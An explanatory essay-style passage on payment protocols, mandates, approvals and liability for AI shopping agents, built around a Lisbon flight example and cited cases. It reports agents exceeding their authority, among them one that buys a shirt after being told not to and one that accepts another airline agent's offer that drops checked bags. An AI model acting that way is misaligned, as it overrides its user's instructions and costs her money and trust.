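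This design uses agency law's idea of limited authority but not its duty of loyalty. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and has other parties check what it does. AP2's idea of authority is also much narrower than the Restatement's, because the companies read an instruction literally and only compare a purchase with a list of limits. Having the agent repeat the instruction back is closer to the conditional-intention view, because it tests whether the record matches what the traveller meant.

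AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits she can set on a payment's recipient, method, amount and date. For repeated payments, she can also set how often the agent may pay and how much it may spend in total.

The checkout mandate limits which sellers and items are acceptable. It identifies each acceptable item by a code, which works better for shoes than for flights. For "a return ticket to Lisbon in June", the agent might have to list every combination of flights the traveller would accept. Developers can add new kinds of limit if they also specify how to check them. If the airline is unsure whether it can meet the traveller's request, it can require her to come back and confirm the purchase.

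### Which tickets the protocol stops

If the traveller sets only a maximum price and lists the flights she would accept, the protocol stops one of the five purchases:

| Case | Does the protocol stop the purchase? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary sale at €280 | No | It is within her limits |
| B: €280 because of a strike | No | None of the listed limits concerns strikes |
| C: €280 after she has dropped the trip | Only if the mandate has expired | Nobody knows that she has changed her mind |
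| D: €3 by mistake | Only if she has set a minimum | The maximum is compulsory but the minimum is optional |
| E: €310 | Yes | It exceeds her maximum |

Stopping case E is an important benefit. Her €300 limit is in a signed record outside the agent's memory, so the agent cannot spend more, even if it loses the limit when summarising a long conversation or knowingly decides to exceed it. If a payment company lets the €310 purchase through, it has failed to make a required check, which would be a good reason for it to bear the loss.

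The protocol gives less protection against a misreading before she signs. If the agent treats her €300 as excluding a €10 card fee, it may put a maximum of €310 in the mandate. She can correct the figure on the screen, but people who approve nearly everything, as many users of coding agents do, may not notice it.

Case C depends on the expiry time. AP2 recommends making this as short as the task allows, and a sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. An agent waiting for a fare to fall may need several weeks. The traveller could sign a new mandate every week, which would remind her of the order, but she might miss a good fare if she forgot to sign.

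In case D, a minimum price would mainly protect the airline, so she has little reason to set one. In case B, the airline could ask her to confirm, but it has little reason to draw attention to its own strike. She could protect herself in advance by listing only refundable tickets, if the airline gives them separate codes. The protocol can therefore deal with some risks she never thought about, if she thinks of a suitable precaution.

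### What a signature proves

Under AP2, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the user and each company saw. If the traveller denies setting a €350 maximum, the payment company can produce the mandate. If the airline says the agent ordered a different flight, the hash will show whether it did.

But the traveller may not have signed the open mandate herself. AP2 lets a trusted company that provides the agent sign with its own key after she approves the mandate on screen. The signature then proves that the company vouched for her approval, which is weaker evidence if her dispute is with that company.

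Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that a user's signature cannot prove that the agent understood her preferences, acted in her interest or was free of outside incentives. In Wagman's example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly leaves out checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered what the agent had ordered, but the family did not get the holiday they asked for.

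A mandate could prevent some of those mistakes by limiting the dates and requiring checked bags, but "near the beach" is harder to define, and nobody can list everything that might spoil a holiday. Lieber made the same point about the instruction to fetch soupmeat.

The law firm FBT Gibbons distinguishes machine-readable permission from legal authority. In its example, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The usual product is unavailable, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The order is within the spending limit and substitution settings. A court would still have to decide whether "reorder the usual toner" covered this order, and the settings would be only part of the evidence.

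Records can also be accurate but unconnected. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to the shop that the user approved weeks earlier. The agent's provider records the instruction, the shop records the order, and the payment service records the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. A shop that used AP2 would have refused the order because the agent had no signed mandate to buy, but a shop outside the system would have no reason to refuse it.

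Luitel also discusses the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. But it would not expressly require records that connect the instruction to the order and the charge across different companies.

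### Approving each purchase

OpenAI chose a simpler design for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without seeing the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint.

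This design requires a fresh human decision even for small purchases, and it would change several of the Lisbon cases. In case C, the traveller would see the request, remember that she was no longer going and decline. In case E, she could decide whether to pay €310, and if she approved, the purchase would be her own act under any of the five positions. But in case B, she would see a fare of €280 and might still not know about the strike. In case D, approval could hurt her, because it would show that she had seen the €3 price.

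She also has to be available to approve the purchase. If the fare falls at 3 a.m. and rises again by breakfast, she misses it, even though she used an agent partly to avoid this. Wagman therefore thinks that requiring approval for every purchase will not last and should not, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa also expected most purchases by agents to need the consumer's approval at first.

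While people learn how far they can trust these agents, asking every time seems sensible for expensive or unusual purchases. It is harder to justify for a weekly order of milk. The protocol allows the user either to approve a particular purchase herself or to sign an open mandate and let the agent buy in her absence.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Regulation E and the European directive were drafted around whether the customer authorised a payment. In Wagman's holiday example, the customer did authorise the payments but complains about the agent's judgement. OpenAI leaves deliveries and returns to merchants and preserves existing card-dispute protections, but Wagman notes that those protections do not clearly settle who should bear such a loss. FBT Gibbons adds that the systems for reversing card payments are better suited to fraud than to a claim that a genuine agent exceeded its instructions.

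At a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, an American payments company owned by large banks, lawyers and banks discussed who should pay when an AI agent exceeds a customer's instructions. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer told the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

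The attorney's proposal fits case E well, but it would not help the traveller in case B or C, where the agent did what she told it to. It could also encourage providers to argue, often correctly, that instructions were vague.

*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. A bank's contract cannot take away consumers' rights under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so these terms cannot make customers liable for theft. The terms matter more where the law is unclear, such as when a customer gives software access to an account and it overspends.

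Other major banks are trying to avoid the problem by stopping AI agents from accessing customers' accounts. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports these moves and says lawyers expect litigation to test the limits of consumer protection law. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest a compromise for digital platforms generally. A platform could not refuse an agent just because it was automated, provided the agent met standards such as clear user authorisation, reliable records and revocable access. Their argument rests on an economic model and illustrative simulations, not on data about real disputes.

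Wagman would settle liability in advance, perhaps by putting each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies similarly gave everyone a reason to upgrade to chip cards by making whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. A similar rule for agents could make a payment company bear the loss if it failed to check a signed limit, and the agent's provider bear it if the agent ignored a clear instruction.

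Such a rule is harder to apply to the agent's judgement. A company either had a chip reader or did not, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a hotel is too far from the beach. Wagman therefore wants mandates to record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". She also proposes a duty of loyalty for agents. The European Union and the United States would still have to decide who pays when an agent that meets this duty makes a mistake that no mandate covers.

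### When to act, ask or stop

Researchers have proposed richer limits than the protocol's lists. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without further approval. An action must pass four tests to be inside it:

- It is what the user asked for.
- It rests on acceptable evidence.
- It follows a permitted method.
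- The agent has authority to do it.

The envelope D is the set of available actions that pass all four tests, σ, ε, π and ι. If A is the set of all available actions, then D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks the user at its boundary. Outside the envelope, it must refer the decision to someone with authority or do nothing.

In one example, an employee's agent has to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must also use fare data less than 15 minutes old. If the increase is close to the cap, the agent asks before rebooking.

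An agent often cannot be certain that an action passes all four tests. In a second version, the probability that it does must reach a threshold, which is higher for more serious actions. If an action has a 97% chance of passing each test and the chances are independent, it has only about an 89% chance of passing all four. With a threshold of 90%, the agent could not act alone.

This approach would help in case B. An agent that knew about the strike would be less sure that the traveller wanted the ticket, so it would have to ask her. It could ask the airline to hold the fare until she answered, as the agent in the rebooking example can. But somebody has to choose the threshold and estimate the probabilities, and language models are not very good at predicting what a particular person wants. Armesto and Kolb offer a framework and ways to test it, but no experimental results.

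The envelope combines the authority view with a limited version of the demand for fresh human decisions. It must also still apply when one agent delegates to another, a case that version 0.2 of the payment protocol does not cover. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats each delegation as a term in a contract, with conditions and an expiry time, and requires permissions to narrow at each step. If the traveller's agent asked another agent to book the flight, it could pass on a limit no higher than her €300.

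*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's authority can shrink after it is granted, when the evidence that justified it no longer applies. The authority can grow again later, but never beyond the maximum that the principal set. The system numbers each new state of the agent's authority. If the system approves a share order under number 41 and the agent's trading limit then falls, the number becomes 42, and a final check rejects the old order before it reaches the market.

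This resembles the Restatement's rule on changed circumstances. News of a strike could reduce the Lisbon agent's authority from buying tickets to recommending them. Shajari tested the idea only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, and it works only for changes that someone has arranged for the system to detect. For example, an airline could publish strike warnings in a form that software can read. In case C, only the traveller's mind has changed, and the system could not detect that unless she left some trace, such as a deleted calendar entry.
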